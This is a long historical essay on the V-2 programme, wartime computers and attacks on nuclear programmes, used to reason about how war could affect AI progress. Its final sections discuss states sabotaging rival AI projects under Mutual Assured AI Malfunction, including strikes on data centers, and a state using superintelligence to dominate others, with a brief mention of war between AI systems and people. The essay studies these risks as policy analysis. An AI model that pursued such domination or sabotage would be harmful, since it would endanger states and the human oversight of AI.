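*Prelude to the Space Age* (Winter, 1983) describes the rocket societies that enthusiasts founded in Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain in the 1920s and 1930s. Their members wanted to reach the Moon and the planets, but had little money and hardly any idea what a spacecraft would look like. A 1923 book by Hermann Oberth inspired many of them. Oberth showed mathematically that liquid fuels could supply far more energy than the gunpowder in traditional rockets.

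The extra energy matters because of the way a rocket gains speed. It burns its fuel and throws the hot gas out behind it at a speed u. If the rocket weighs m₀ at launch and m₁ when the fuel runs out, then without gravity or air resistance it gains a speed of

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly, so each extra kilogram of fuel adds less speed than the last. The rocket's speed rises in direct proportion to the exhaust speed. Alcohol burning in liquid oxygen gives a much faster exhaust than gunpowder.

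The American physicist Robert Goddard described a rocket flight to the Moon in 1919 and began experimenting with liquid fuels the next year. He made great progress with only a handful of assistants but refused to share his results, and Winter thinks he therefore had very little technical influence. The societies shared more. Their members built test stands, learned to handle liquid oxygen, and cooled engines by passing the fuel around the combustion chamber before burning it. But their engines were tiny. In 1930, one that Oberth developed produced seven kilograms of thrust for 90 seconds, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German research in the field of rocketry and space flight (1920-1945)*.

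### The army takes over

Karl Becker, a German artillery officer, had worked on the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 80 miles away in 1918. He wanted a rocket that could carry more and fly farther than any artillery shell. At a meeting in December 1930, the army approved about $50,000 a year for rocket research. A colonel there warned that another country might otherwise "surprise us with the new weapon".

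At first the army paid outsiders to do the work. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) describes how a group of Berlin amateurs demonstrated a rocket for Becker in June 1932. It rose less than half a mile and crashed a mile away. Becker also distrusted the group's leader, Rudolf Nebel, who loved publicity and kept poor records. The army broke with Nebel and started its own programme at Kummersdorf, south of Berlin. It hired the group's most promising member, a 20-year-old student named Wernher von Braun, and paid him 300 marks a month to write a secret doctoral thesis on liquid-fuel rockets. His new test stand had instruments to measure thrust, pressure and fuel flow, which the amateurs had rarely recorded consistently.

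Hitler's rise to power in 1933 let the army get rid of everyone else in the field. By the end of 1934 it had hired the leading amateurs or forced nearly all their groups to close, and it had denounced Nebel to the secret police. Winter reports that Friedrich Sander, who made sea-rescue rockets, went to prison for four years for selling some to the Italian government.

However, civilian rocketry was already weak when the army stepped in. Nebel's colleagues had accused him of fraud, and the group lost its launch site because it couldn't pay a water bill of 1,600 marks. The ban applied to people who built rockets and to anyone who wrote about their military uses, but the authorities still allowed some discussion of space. One German magazine about space travel kept publishing until paper ran short in 1943.

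### Building the V-2

In 1936 the army set the requirements for the missile that Nazi propagandists later named the V-2. It had to carry a one-tonne warhead 270 kilometres, twice the range of the Paris Gun with a hundred times its payload. That required an engine with 25 tonnes of thrust, more than 3,500 times that of Oberth's. The army and the air force opened a joint research centre at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in May 1937, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands.

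The outbreak of war had mixed effects on the programme. In September 1939 the army's commander gave it priority, but in return he wanted the missile ready by September 1941 instead of 1943. In November Hitler cut its steel quota from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, later blamed Hitler's doubts for long delays. In *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the historian Michael Neufeld concludes from the programme's own records that the fights over priority delayed the programme by only months. Most of the delay came from engineering difficulties that money and urgency could not remove.

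The V-2 first flew successfully on October 3, 1942, travelling about 120 miles and leaving the atmosphere on the way. Hitler approved production that December, but the missile was far from ready. During training launches in the winter of 1943–44, V-2s kept breaking up as they fell back through the air.

Becker, Dornberger and eventually Hitler also believed that Germany was in a missile race with the United States. They had no good evidence of a race and little information about Goddard. Neufeld calls this an ironic mirror image of the American fear of a German atomic bomb, which led the United States to build its own, though the Germans had less reason for their fear. The imagined race helped Dornberger and his superiors justify a programme that eventually cost about two billion marks.

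### The raid on Peenemünde

British intelligence discovered the programme in the spring of 1943. On the night of August 17, about 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde, mainly to kill the people developing the missile. Some target flares landed in the wrong place, and about a third of the first wave bombed a camp for forced labourers. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020) gives a death toll of 735, nearly all slave labourers. Other counts include about 170 Germans, among them Walter Thiel, the head of engine development.

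Estimates of the delay range from about a month to six months. Group Captain John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target, put it at six months in an account that The National Archives reproduces. Dornberger thought it was four to six weeks, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote of six to eight weeks. Britain's official historians later suggested that this raid and attacks on other sites might together have caused a two-month delay. American investigators who assessed the bombing in 1945 called the raid ineffective, although they could not visit Peenemünde, which Soviet forces occupied.

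The lower estimates are more convincing. Test launches resumed on October 6, seven weeks after the raid. Searby also had an interest in the raid's success. The missile kept breaking up that winter, so an undamaged factory would only have produced defective V-2s sooner. The army didn't fire its first V-2s at Paris and London until September 8, 1944, nearly 13 months after the raid, and most of that time went on technical faults and moving production.

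Within days of the raid, officials chose an old mine near the town of Nordhausen for an underground factory. The move made the programme harder to attack, and Allied bombers could do little damage to the factory for the rest of the war.

### Deaths, costs and results

*"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (Neufeld, 2020) describes how the SS brought concentration camp prisoners to enlarge the mine. The prisoners slept in the tunnels while blasting went on day and night, and guards shot or beat to death those who couldn't keep up. About 3,000 had died by the end of the first winter, and the SS sent another 3,000 ill or dying prisoners to their deaths in other camps. Of the 60,000 people who passed through the whole camp system around Nordhausen, 20,000 to 25,000 died.

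Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2, and most of the others to a programme for building fighter aircraft. The missile killed a little over 5,000 people, mostly in London and Antwerp, so about twice as many people died making it as were killed by it. The V-2 programme's managers share the blame with the SS, because they had agreed to use camp prisoners in the spring of 1943, before the raid.

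Germany got very little from the V-2. In *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, Neufeld (2020) argues that the rocket came too early to be useful, not too late to win the war, because it had neither a nuclear warhead nor accurate guidance. In an interview with HistoryNet, he put its probable error at about ten miles, which made it pointless to aim at anything smaller than a large city. The army fired about 3,000 V-2s, carrying about 3,000 tonnes of explosive in total. The British dropped roughly half that weight of bombs on Peenemünde in one night.

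Each V-2 also cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, the air force's simpler flying bomb. For the price of 3,000 V-2s, Germany could have built 30,000 V-1s, more than the 22,000 V-1s it launched. The V-1 also burdened the Allies more, because they could shoot it down and committed many guns and aircraft to doing so. They had no defence against the V-2 and spent much less trying to stop it.

Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, cites an American estimate that the V-weapons made in 1944 and 1945 took the same resources as 24,000 fighters. Germany was building 36,000 aircraft a year at the time. The estimate includes the V-1, and Germany lacked the fuel and trained pilots to fly that many more fighters. But even a few thousand more would probably have done more for its defence than the V-2 did.

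### Rockets after the war

Von Braun and his closest colleagues hid in Bavaria in 1945 and waited for American troops. The US Army wanted their knowledge, and wanted to keep the men away from other countries and from its rivals in the American air force. In *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, a 2019 National WWII Museum interview, Neufeld says that at least 1,000 German and Austrian specialists had come to the United States by the 1960s, about a fifth of them in von Braun's group. That group launched the first American satellite and designed the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Defense Department covered up what the group's members had known about the camps, and little of this became public until the 1980s.

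Soviet engineers went to Germany to study the V-2 and then built a copy, the R-1. They most needed help with guidance. One of them, Chertok, recalls in his memoirs a colleague telling Sergei Korolev, later the chief Soviet rocket designer, that any Soviet aircraft factory could make the body as well as the Germans, "but we still don't know how to make the instruments". After 1947 the Soviet programme relied very little on the Germans. It had experienced people of its own, including Korolev, who had learned the field in a Soviet rocket society in the 1930s. Members of the American Rocket Society had also founded a company to make engines. German work saved both countries time, but both already had some expertise.

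Neufeld thinks the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as ten years. Military money paid for large engines, guidance systems and enough staff to develop all the parts of a rocket together. The V-2 was still far from able to reach orbit. It weighed about 12.5 tonnes at launch, of which 8.7 tonnes were fuel and oxygen, and its exhaust speed was about 2 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, it could gain at most 2.4 kilometres a second, while a satellite needs nearly 8. To reach that speed with the same exhaust, a single-stage rocket would have to be 98 percent fuel and oxygen by weight. Engineers solved this problem with faster exhausts and with rockets in stages, which drop their empty tanks on the way up. The first satellite, Sputnik, was launched on October 4, 1957, fifteen years and a day after the V-2's first successful flight.

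It is harder to say what military control held back. In Germany it ended public experiments and most exchange with foreign researchers, and it ruled out scientific research rockets like those Soviet engineers flew in 1936. In March 1944 the secret police arrested von Braun, apparently because he and some colleagues had said at a party that their main task was to build a spaceship. But nobody in Germany had been about to pay for spaceflight, so the army can hardly have delayed it much.

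The engineers' aims changed less than their employer's. According to The New York Review of Books, von Braun pushed for a rocket that could reach space and did not care whether the army had a sensible use for it. With steady army funding, he made far faster progress than the amateurs had. In exchange, soldiers decided what the rockets were for and who could work on them. Von Braun and his colleagues also went along with the deaths of thousands of prisoners. A takeoff scenario that covers only whether a war would speed up or delay AI could miss changes this large.

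Not all features of the German rocket programme would be likely to recur. Its use of slave labour came from the Nazi regime, and the American radar programme grew just as quickly without it. Secrecy, military aims and the exclusion of outsiders are common to many countries' weapons programmes, so they are better guides to what might happen to AI.

### Would rockets have stayed small in peacetime?

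The case that military funding brought large rockets earlier is strong up to about 1940. When the German army surveyed the field in 1929, it found that neither industry nor the technical universities were interested in developing liquid-fuel rockets. The amateur rocket societies lived on subscriptions and gifts, and no business had a use for a rocket that would repay the cost of an engine with 25 tonnes of thrust. Weapons and Warfare argues that the leap from small experiments to a huge programme would not have happened so early without the Nazi regime, which rearmed very quickly and with little regard for cost.

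Even without the war, rockets would probably have become large eventually. The German army began funding rocket development under a democratic government, more than two years before Hitler took power, and the Soviet Union had its own programme. Any country with nuclear weapons would also have had a strong reason to want long-range missiles, since a nuclear warhead makes up for poor aim. But nuclear weapons were a product of the war. Without the war or any military rivalry, rockets might for decades have remained instruments for studying the upper atmosphere.

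Rocketry needed an army to make it large, but AI is already a large industry because private companies spend enormous sums on it. By taking control of that industry, a government that wanted AI for a war could do much of what the German army did.

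## Computing: advanced by war in some places, stopped in others

The Second World War sped up electronic computing in Britain and the United States, but it delayed or ended other computer projects, including the one that was furthest ahead in 1939. When the war began, inventors in several countries were already working on automatic calculators, most with very little money. Each machine's fate depended largely on whether anyone thought it could soon help win the war. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has nevertheless argued that computing as a whole improved smoothly through the war. If he is right, forecasters have some justification for extending today's AI trends through a future war.

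### Two machines built for the war

Colossus helped British codebreakers read messages between German army headquarters. The Germans used a cipher machine called the Lorenz, whose rotating wheels disguised each letter. To find the wheels' starting positions, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park tried one setting after another and counted how often a telltale statistical pattern appeared. Their first machine for this ran two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns, but the tapes kept slipping out of step. For Colossus, Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, proposed generating the wheel patterns electronically, so that only the message tape had to move.

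His design needed about 1,600 vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch electric currents far faster than moving parts can. Experts at Bletchley doubted that so many tubes would work reliably together. Flowers knew from telephone equipment that tubes rarely failed if they were left on, and he went ahead with the Post Office's support. His team started in February 1943, and the first Colossus worked that December. It read 5,000 characters a second. A version five times as fast went into service on June 1, 1944, five days before the Allied landings in Normandy. Ten machines were running when the war ended. One part of government built Colossus for another, so there is no contract price to compare with that of ENIAC, its American counterpart.

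The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, which gun crews used to aim. Each table required hundreds of trajectories or more, and a person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to compute one. John Mauchly, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, had suggested an electronic calculator in August 1942, but nobody acted on the idea until the army fell badly behind with its tables. The contract, dated June 5, 1943, began with $61,700, and the final cost was about $487,000. ENIAC had some 18,000 tubes and could do 5,000 additions a second. It computed a trajectory in 30 seconds, about 2,400 times as fast as a person.

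ENIAC ran its first real problem, a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, in December 1945, about three months after Japan's surrender. It had taken 30 months to build, compared with ten for Colossus. It was funded for the war effort but produced no firing tables in time to be used in the war. The army used it until 1955.

### Konrad Zuse in Berlin

Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, began building a computer, the Z1, in 1936 with his parents' money and help from friends. He finished it before anyone had designed the American machines, according to *Konrad Zuse's Early Computers* (Rojas, 2023). The Z1 stored numbers in binary and read its instructions from punched film, but its hand-cut metal plates tended to jam. Zuse then turned to telephone relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets.

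The army drafted Zuse on August 26, 1939, and he spent six months at the front. His friend Helmut Schreyer tried to get him released by offering to build an automatic air-defence system within two years, but was told the war would be over by then. The aircraft manufacturer Henschel eventually got Zuse back to Berlin to supervise its structural calculations, and he also worked on his own machines.

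The German authorities did give Zuse some support. The country's aeronautical research institute paid for part of the Z3, his first relay computer with a full set of arithmetic operations. He showed it to visitors from the institute on May 12, 1941, according to *Oprema* (2019), a history of a later computer built in Jena. He then received a loan and a military contract for a larger machine, the Z4, and by early 1945 his company had 20 employees. He also built two small machines that calculated corrections to the wings of Henschel's flying bombs, and the factory used one of them. Rojas concludes that the Z3 would have been finished sooner without the war, although the war also gave Zuse an argument for funding it.

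Bombing did more lasting damage than the draft. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in December 1943, the same month that Colossus first worked. Rojas (2026) points out in *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer* that only a few people had ever seen it running. Much of its documentation was also lost. In the early 1960s Zuse had his company build a replica, partly to prove what he had invented. The Z4 survived because a colleague got it onto a train out of Berlin by misrepresenting its strategic value. Though nearly complete, it stayed in storage for years until a Swiss university leased it and installed it in 1950.

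Zuse also fell behind for reasons other than the war. The Z3 took three seconds to multiply two numbers, about a thousand times as long as ENIAC. When Schreyer told a group of academics in 1938 that an electronic calculating machine would need 2,000 tubes, they groaned in disbelief. Colossus used nearly that many five years later. Zuse himself doubted that tubes would ever be as cheap and reliable as relays. His machines also had no conditional jump, an instruction that makes a program's next step depend on a result. With more money and no bombing, he might have stayed ahead in relay computers, but other countries would probably still have built fast electronic ones first.

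### Two American ideas that lost their people

At Iowa State College, the physicist John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry built an electronic machine for solving systems of linear equations. By 1942 its arithmetic worked, but the device that recorded intermediate results on cards still made too many errors. Atanasoff then left for the navy's ordnance laboratory and Berry took a defence-related job in California. Nobody completed the machine, and the college later took it apart. The project stopped because the two people who understood the machine had more urgent work, not because an official had compared it with other projects and rejected it.

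Its ideas may have survived anyway. Mauchly had visited Atanasoff in June 1941, and in 1973 an American judge ruled that ENIAC's inventors had derived their basic idea from Atanasoff. Historians still disagree about how much that visit influenced ENIAC. If the judge was right, wartime funding let another group develop the idea on a far larger scale after the war had scattered the original project's staff.

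In 1940 the mathematician Norbert Wiener sent a proposal for a fast computer to Vannevar Bush, the head of the American committee that funded the radar laboratory at MIT. Wiener wanted electronic arithmetic, binary numbers and magnetic storage, all of which later became standard. *The Wiener Memorandum on the Mechanical Solution of Partial Differential Equations* (Masani, Randell and Saeks, 1987) revisits the design. Bush set the proposal aside because the computer would take too long to be of use. Wiener never built it and turned to predicting the paths of enemy aircraft. He later recalled that the computer had not seemed a high enough priority at that stage of preparing for war.

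Bush may have had another reason to say no. He had invented the differential analyzer, which solved equations with rotating shafts and wheels, and in 1935 he had raised money from the Rockefeller Foundation for a better one. *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (Owens, 1986) quotes a senior MIT engineer who expected that machine to "mark the start of a new era in mechanized calculus". If Bush agreed, he had little reason to risk backing Wiener's design, even in peacetime.

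### Useful before the war ends

Wartime funders tended to choose machines that they expected to use before the fighting stopped. A simple formula shows how strongly this favours quick projects. Let V be the value of a machine to the war effort, d the number of years it takes to build, and e the chance that the war ends in any given year. The machine's expected value at the start is then

V(1 − e)^d

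If the war has a 50 percent chance of ending each year, a ten-month project like Colossus has about a 56 percent chance of finishing before the war ends. A 30-month project like ENIAC has about an 18 percent chance, so it would have to be more than three times as valuable to be an equally good choice.

The decision depends on e, which funders can easily misjudge. The Germans who rejected Schreyer's two-year project expected a short war, but it lasted nearly six years. The Americans who signed the ENIAC contract in 1943 expected to need firing tables for longer than they did. A government expecting a war of a few months would probably use its AI chips for existing military systems, while one expecting a war of several years would have more reason to train stronger models.

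Five famous machines can't establish a general rule, partly because projects that funders rejected before anyone wrote much down have left no trace. Projects can also end without any decision by a funder, as the Iowa machine did. A small AI project could stop in the same way if its researchers were drafted or moved to military work, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

### One machine secret, the other public

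The British government kept Colossus secret for about 30 years. It dismantled most of the machines after the war, Flowers burned his drawings, and the staff could not tell anyone what they had done. Flowers later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine. The bank's officials didn't believe it would work, and he wasn't allowed to tell them that he had already built several.

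The secrecy also distorted the history of computing. Little about Colossus became public before the mid-1970s, and by then ENIAC had long been famous as the first electronic computer. The first public account can last for decades. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) still called ENIAC the first electronic automatic computer, though that can be defended because Colossus was built for one kind of task.

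Some knowledge still spread through people who remembered what was possible. Max Newman, who had run the Bletchley section that used Colossus, later set up a computer laboratory at the University of Manchester, where a small electronic computer ran a stored program in June 1948. Newman could draw on his experience without publishing the details. Engineers without such a colleague had to work out for themselves whether thousands of tubes would work reliably.

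ENIAC had also been secret during the war, but the army and the university unveiled it in February 1946. That summer the Moore School taught a two-month course on designing electronic computers, which covered the plans for ENIAC's successor, a machine that would store its program in the same memory as its data. The British scientist Maurice Wilkes attended part of the course, then built a computer at Cambridge that used a memory adapted from wartime radar and first ran in May 1949. Others who had attended the course or read the plans also started projects. ENIAC had far more influence on later computers than the secret Colossus, although Colossus had helped Britain win the war and ENIAC was finished too late to do so.

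### Did computing grow smoothly through the war?

Kurzweil thinks none of these interruptions shows up in the long-term trend. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described a "smooth progression for 110 years", beginning with the machines used for the 1890 American census, and said that neither the world wars nor the Great Depression had any visible effect on it. The investor Steve Jurvetson made much the same claim about the wars in steve.blog's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009).

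Kurzweil builds the curve from individual machines, dividing each one's computations per second by its inflation-adjusted price. He plots the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth forms a straight line. The version in *The Singularity Is Nearer* covers 1939 to 2023 and shows the best value achieved. He leaves out earlier machines to make the comparison fairer, but says rough estimates for them extend the trend back to the 1880s.

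A chart of the best machines to date hides setbacks, because a record can't fall even if bombs destroy the machine that set it. At worst, the line stays flat until someone builds a better machine. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (steve.blog, 2024) describes thousands of "invisible dots" below the line, for machines that set no record.

The scale also makes interruptions hard to see. In Jurvetson's version, the computing power that a dollar buys rises by a factor of 10²¹ over 128 years, or an average of about 46 percent a year. If all progress had stopped for five years and then resumed at the same rate, the curve would end up about 6.6 times lower than it otherwise would. Each mark on the chart's vertical axis stands for a factor of 100, so a reader could easily miss the loss, which would be less than half the distance between two marks.

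Data from the 1940s are sparse. Only about a dozen designs for large automatic calculators had run anywhere by 1945, so a chart limited to the best of them can have only a handful of wartime points. Their prices are also doubtful, because machines such as Colossus were not for sale. The sources listed for Kurzweil's 2005 chart in *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* include several online chronologies and data collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so Moravec's similar chart does not independently confirm it.

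In a note to his chart in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) estimates that computing speed rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and he links the acceleration to wartime electronic computers. Those figures imply average growth of about 19 percent a year in the first period and 41 percent in the second.

The economist Nordhaus tested the trend with price and performance data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to modern computers. He found a sharp break around the Second World War, most likely in 1944, although the data can't rule out neighbouring years. The table converts his growth rates into ordinary annual percentages. Each row compares the typical machine of one period with that of the next.

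| Periods compared | Growth in speed per year | Fall in cost per computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 2% | 1% |
| 1900–39 to 1940–49 | 21% | 5% |
| 1940–49 to 1950–59 | 60% | 32% |
| 1950–59 to 1960–69 | 55% | 35% |
| 1960–69 to 1970–79 | 28% | 27% |

These figures are inconsistent with the claim of smooth growth. Unexpectedly, computing improved much faster after the war than before it. Speed also rose well before costs fell. The first electronic computers were very fast but very expensive, and most of the fall in cost came once companies and universities were building them in peacetime.

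The pre-war figures are the least reliable part of this test. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. He puts the best pre-war machines at 10 to 100 times the speed of a person, well below Moravec's thousandfold figure. But correcting an error of that size could not raise the estimate of pre-war growth from 2 percent a year to anything near the rates of the 1950s.

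The war's share of the break is harder to estimate. Zuse, Schreyer and Atanasoff had all started work in peacetime, and IBM was already paying for a large relay computer at Harvard. Electronic computers would certainly have come without a war. But before ENIAC nobody had offered to pay for 18,000 tubes in one untested machine, and the foundations that supported large calculators had chosen Bush's machines, which computed with shafts and wheels. The war probably brought large electronic computers forward by several years.

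### Extending AI trends through a war

For AI forecasters, a shift in the lead from one country to another may matter more than the world trend. Computing speed rose from the Z3 to ENIAC, even though an air raid had destroyed the Z3 in Germany and ENIAC was in the United States. *Oprema* reports that when American forces left Jena in June 1945, they took Herbert Kortum, who later became a leading figure in German computing. A war that ruins the leading country may leave the world trend intact but change who wins a race to build AI.

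A five-year halt would barely be visible on a chart of 128 years, but it would last more than three times as long as the 18-month takeoff described earlier. Even if computing always returns to its trend within a decade, such a halt could make a forecast for 2028 badly wrong.

Kurzweil's curve also measures the price of computing, while the growth of AI depends on the total amount. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post that extends his curve to 2023 and defends it as a guide to the future, mentions other analyses in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to three years. Training compute grows 16-fold in two years if it doubles every six months, the rate mentioned earlier. If better prices account for at most a doubling in that time, the other factor of eight has to come mainly from buying more chips. A war could cut off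 those extra chips without making the best existing chip less efficient, so the loss would not appear on the curve.

Engineers in the 1940s could build computers from telephone relays and radio tubes, which factories in many countries made. Now a single war, over Taiwan, could stop most of the supply of advanced AI chips.

The wartime record supports the narrower claim that a world war need not stop computing everywhere. It also shows that extending a trend can give estimates that are too high or too low. The typical machine of 1900–39 was about 18 times as fast as a person. At the pre-war rate of growth, machines in the 1950s would have been about 40 times as fast as a person, but the typical one was 118,000 times as fast.

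## Attacks on a rival's programme: from heavy water to AI sabotage

The airmen who destroyed Konrad Zuse's computer in 1943 did not know it existed, but other attackers have deliberately targeted a rival's programme to keep the rival from getting a new technology, most often nuclear weapons. These attacks have usually delayed the programme by months or a few years, and one of the best known may have made the target country try harder. Some strategists expect states to target advanced AI projects in the same way, and a few think the threat of sabotage could prevent an AI race.

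### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

| Attack | Target | Damage | Estimated delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1943–44 | Heavy-water plant at Vemork | Commandos wrecked the production cells, bombers hit the plant, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock | Months after the first raid; in the end Germany had too little heavy water for a working reactor | Germany repaired the plant, then gave it up after the bombing |
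| Iraq, 1981 | Osirak research reactor, not yet running | Destroyed | Disputed: up to ten years, or none | A secret programme to enrich uranium |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 broken | Almost none to about two years | Iran replaced the machines and added more |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | Severe; Israel also killed leading scientists | A few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

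The Allies attacked Vemork because they feared a German atomic bomb. German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons down, for a reactor, and the plant was their only large source. The attacks probably helped to prevent a working German reactor, but they can hardly have delayed a bomb, because German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a large weapons programme. The Allies didn't know about this decision, just as the German rocket officers didn't know that they had no American rival.

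Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid backfired. The reactor was poorly suited to making material for a bomb, foreign technicians and inspectors would have been watching it, and Iraq's leaders had not firmly committed to building one. After the raid they started a much larger secret programme, and within ten years Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons.

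Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the former commander of Israel's air force for making the job easier. Both views could be right, since the raid may have closed one route to a bomb while giving Iraq a stronger motive to find another. But the delay became permanent only because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which started a war that was not about its nuclear programme.

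The attacks on Iran had a similar drawback. Iran replaced the centrifuges that the Stuxnet computer worm had broken. The bombing in 2025 destroyed equipment but left the attackers knowing less about what remained. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026, in a war that Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes as spreading to data centers.

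Famous cases may not be typical. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. A state was more likely to do either if it had already fought the other country, if the other government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests were far apart. At least the last two conditions would apply to an American president considering an attack on a Chinese AI project. However, none of the targets in the table had nuclear weapons, and China does. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, but decided against it.

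### Why a takeoff could start a war

War destroys things both sides want, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. The Strange Cities essay uses political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why they sometimes go to war anyway. The reason that matters most for AI is that a state about to become much stronger can't make promises its rival will believe.

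Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 in the fighting whoever won, so war is worth 30 to each. Both would prefer any division that gives them more than 30. Now suppose one state is about to build superintelligence, after which it would be certain to win a war. It could promise its rival 40 and keep 60, which would leave both better off than war. But once it had superintelligence, it could take all 100, and the rival would gain nothing by resisting. The rival therefore has to choose between 30 from fighting now and nothing later.

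In the earlier calculation about AI 2027, q was the chance that the leading country would use its AI to dominate the other. This example shows why an assurance does little to lower q. States usually keep their promises because they expect to meet again and could be punished for cheating, but a country with an overwhelming lead would have no punishment to fear.

A slower takeoff would help, because power would shift less between one agreement and the next. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to a war between AI systems and people, and recommends capping increases in AI's abilities for this reason. A temporary pause is riskier, because, as the Strange Cities essay warns, progress after a pause, or secret work during one, could be more sudden and destabilising than if nobody had paused.

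States may also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other's hackers had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

Leaders act on what they believe about AI, so their beliefs matter as much as the technology. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push a state to attack first. According to the newsletter Import AI, their answer depends largely on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI. This is a problem for people who want governments to take superintelligence seriously, because a president they persuade may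 also be more willing to bomb a data center.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would make it safe to attack a nuclear power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an attacker could never test its plan in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep them off computer networks. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, accepts that leaders might strike because they feared such an attack on their own weapons, even if it was technically a fantasy. But he also gives reasons why China might not want to attack American AI projects. It could let the Americans do the expensive research, then copy the results and try to use them better. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AI built by a private company.

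### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence based on the temptation to strike first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if a state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

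A state can escalate its response in steps. It begins with espionage, to find out what its rival is building. If it sees a serious threat, it moves on to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and then to kinetic attacks on data centers or their power supply. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to stop before any kinetic attack.

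Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can see each other's AI projects, can damage each other's data centers, and have some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that governments should discuss these thresholds, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival takes it as a hostile act. They expect the threat of sabotage to make states more willing to accept inspections, which could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

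Under MAIM, a state strikes first to stop a rival's AI project. This differs from Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff its name recalls, in which each side could retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so the mixed results of attacks on nuclear programmes are fair evidence of how well it might work.

Hendrycks and his co-authors meant MAIM both as a prediction of how states will behave and as advice on how to make that behaviour safer. One could be right without the other. States might sabotage each other without ever reaching a stable standoff, or a standoff might be desirable but unlikely.

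### Where to draw the line

AI improves in small steps, so it may not give a rival an event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack to respond to. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask which step should prompt China to act. If the United States keeps adding chips and training slightly larger models, no single step looks worth a war. In AI 2027, the leading company's research keeps getting faster, and it is hard to say what speed should trigger an attack.

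Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the threshold at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Some researchers think such a fleet could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. The AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff supports them on the time available, but a foreign government would still need to find out when the takeoff had begun.

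Their other answer is that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid. But few countries would gain anything by edging closer to such an attack in peacetime. AI companies, however, have a commercial reason to move towards full automation of research every week, so they would constantly test a vague threshold.

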